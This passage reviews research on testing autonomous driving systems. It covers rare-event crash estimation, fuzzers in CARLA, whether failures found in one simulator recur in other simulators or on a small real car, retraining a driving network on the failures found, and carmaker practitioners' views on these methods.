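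Estimating a crash rate therefore requires data on real traffic. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from recorded traffic how likely each situation is, then estimates the probability of a failure in stages. For example, it might estimate how often two cars come within 5 metres, then how often such encounters come within 2 metres. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester can estimate it without running millions of drives.

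Violation counts are more useful for comparing driving systems under the same tests. In Town01, all five fuzzers found fewer violations in Autoware (average total 130) than in InterFuser (259). This suggests that Autoware coped better with these tests, as Yang and colleagues conclude. However, Autoware ran without the red-light detector, and it may have completed fewer drives.

### Do failures recur in other simulators?

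A failure may also come from the simulator instead of the ADS. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. Each test was a winding road, and the system failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. After a search for failures in one simulator, some of the failing tests were rerun five times in each of the other two. On average, only 47% of these tests failed every time.

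MultiSim runs each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the two agree. On average, 70% of its failures recurred in every rerun in the third simulator. Part of its improvement over searching in a single simulator comes from an easier check, because a failure from MultiSim had to recur in five reruns and a failure from a single simulator had to recur in ten. The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures recurred for one system but only 25% for another.

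These tests are much simpler than a CARLA campaign, so the percentages may not apply there. Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a fault is real. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and model the car as a rigid body, so they could share the same error.

### Do failures recur on a real vehicle?

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulated and real driving with a small car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end system that used a camera and a modular one that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. They also tried two set-ups between full simulation and full reality. In the first, the real car moved but the driving system received simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, they added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data.

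The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

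The simulator produced failures that didn't happen in reality and missed others that did. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight real runs. Its real-world failures had therefore come from perception errors, which the simulator's sensor data was too clean to reveal. The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one with the same throttle, but this difference affected the driving less than the perception errors did.

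The false alarms on the bend are unlikely to be chance, because the car failed in all five simulated runs and in none of the real ones. The evidence for missed failures is weaker. The modular system failed in four of eight real runs and in none of the simulated ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. The study also used a small car in a room, which is very different from a full-size car in CARLA, so it can't show how often either error occurs in CARLA. It does show that a campaign without violations is poor evidence that the real car would be safe.

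### Can developers learn from the failures?

Zhong and colleagues used the failures AutoFuzz found to retrain an ADS, a neural network that drives from camera images. For each of their four CARLA situations, they randomly picked 200 scenarios in which the network had crashed and set aside 100 for testing. A rule-based driver that knew the other road users' true positions then drove the remaining 100. Zhong and colleagues trained the network further on the camera images from the drives that the rule-based driver completed.

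| Situation | Drives used for retraining | Test scenarios fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 of 100 |
| Turning left without traffic lights | 47 | 76 of 100 |
| Crossing a junction without traffic lights | 91 | 100 of 100 |
| Changing lane | 64 | 75 of 100 |

Some of these scenarios would probably have passed on a second run even without retraining, because simulation results can vary between runs. This variation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because only 9% to 14% of collisions disappeared in each rerun when Huai and colleagues tested Apollo.

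The larger weakness is that the test scenarios came from the same situations as the training ones, and the network had failed in all of them, so the results don't show how it would drive elsewhere or whether it began to fail in scenarios it used to handle. Zhong and colleagues call the study preliminary. Running AutoFuzz again on the retrained network, with the same number of drives, would be a stronger test.

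### What practitioners think

Song and colleagues presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at one carmaker. Sixteen of the papers were about generating dangerous scenarios, and AutoFuzz was the subject of one. The practitioners judged the methods from summaries without trying them, so their opinions are about how useful the methods seemed.

They found AutoFuzz promising but couldn't easily adopt it. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely alter, and its tools don't yet support simulation on the scale AutoFuzz needs. They also wanted a common framework for comparing such methods. ADSFuzzEval and Drivora try to provide one for CARLA.

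The practitioners often raised concerns about realism. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and worried that a search aimed only at violations would produce implausible traffic. They were more enthusiastic about CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations a car could still physically handle, so a crash by the ADS is harder to blame on the scenario.

Five practitioners rated 12 questions about testing on a five-point scale before the papers were chosen. Two questions about end-to-end systems tied for first place with 4.4 points: how the design of an ADS should affect its testing, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The credibility of simulation came next, with 4.2. Only one of the 17 papers dealt with completeness, and the practitioners still wanted to know what level of coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it and how it relates to safety. Map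 waypoint coverage is easy to measure, but Yang and colleagues' results connect it only to violation counts, so they don't show how it relates to safety.
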